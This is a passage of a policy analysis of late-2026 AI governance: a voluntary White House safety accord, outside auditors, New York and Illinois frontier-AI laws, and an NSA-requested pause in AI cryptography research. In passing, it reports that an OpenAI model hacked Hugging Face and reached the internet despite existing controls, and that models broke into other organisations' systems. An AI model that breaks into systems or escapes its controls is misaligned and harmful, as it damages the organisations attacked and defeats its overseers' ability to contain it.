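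The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Public accounts of the accord mention no money, contracts or protection from lawsuits in return for signing. The companies' main benefit was that the government left safety to them, at least temporarily. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The prospect of legislation is a kind of condition, but a weak one, because Trump had resisted new safety rules. The accord is therefore not conditional backing in the strict sense, since no company loses any particular support by breaking its terms.

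Some of the terms also changed little. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already followed several of the practices, and that OpenAI's existing controls had failed to stop the model that hacked Hugging Face from reaching the internet. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before its models first broke into other organisations' systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might help, if its members were willing to overrule the chief executive.

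The quality of the outside audits will depend on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so accreditation rules could bring it business, but the question is fair because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can avoid the strict ones.

Even a good audit under the accord would check only whether a developer's controls work, and would not limit the danger. The AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses includes a stricter system, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The forecasters judged that this would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Those figures are guesses, but a cap at least gives officials a set level of risk at which to refuse a company.

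In early December, the White House's AI task force met the accord's signatories and set a deadline for appointing outside auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadline is 31 December and that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These dates make it easier to see who has broken a promise, but the accord still sets no penalty for doing so.

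### State laws as an outside constraint

State laws do bind developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois, where OpenAI had supported a bill to limit liability for disasters, passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The accord's auditors will probably start sooner, but a company can drop them without breaking any law.

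The fines are small. New York's maximum for a first violation, $1 million, is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue. A developer that cared only about money might pay the fine to keep a damaging incident secret. The laws probably have more effect by making information public, since customers, insurers and courts can act on an incident report even if the fine deters nobody.

A state regulator also does not depend on the developer for classified military work, so it can impose a penalty without losing a supplier. A developer cannot escape by moving its headquarters if the law covers companies that do business in the state. The main weakness is political, because the federal government has already threatened to challenge state AI laws in court, and a developer with allies in Washington may hope that the constraint will be removed.

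### The pause in cryptography research

In late 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried to restrain developers directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the agency that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, but VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, could not determine whether they all did.

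Anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had paused work. They said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Outsiders learned of the pauses only around the start of December.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the government. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement did not mention a pause. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

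If Reuters' sources are right, a government can get leading developers to stop valuable research without passing a law or making a public threat. One source said Anthropic lost nearly two months of such work. By some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, so losing that time was a significant competitive sacrifice.

It is much less clear that state backing led the companies to pause. Anthropic apparently paused before Google did, even though the Pentagon still labelled it a supply-chain risk and the company was fighting that label in court. Anthropic may have shared the NSA's concern, or it may have remembered how quickly the Commerce Department closed the company's foreign markets in June. Either motive could restrain a developer that received no state support.

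The government also had an unusually strong interest in this case. Altman said on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" and that the government was right to decide how such research was done. The NSA was considering a requirement that it see important code-breaking results first, which would help it protect American systems and perhaps read other countries' messages. The government's success here does not show that officials would slow a model that was dangerous to the public but useful to the state.

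The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, tried to connect the episode with the accord. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". But the accord came after the private talks had begun, and it sets out no duty to stop research when an agency asks.

Officials can also restrain developers quietly. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House declined in August to publish its framework for evaluating models. Secrecy can protect dangerous details, but it also means that other developers cannot easily learn what conduct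 led to a refusal, and that the public cannot tell whether a favoured company got an easier test.

Reviews of this kind do not seem to drive developers away. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed Trump's June order on frontier models, according to Fortune (2026). BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* treats the review as voluntary, which may partly explain why the companies welcomed the order.

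The restrictions the NSA was considering in December might be harder to accept. They could require an American security clearance for sensitive cryptography research, but the developers employ experts from many countries. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. They would then have a strong reason to continue it abroad. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and predicted that foreign companies would do the research anyway.
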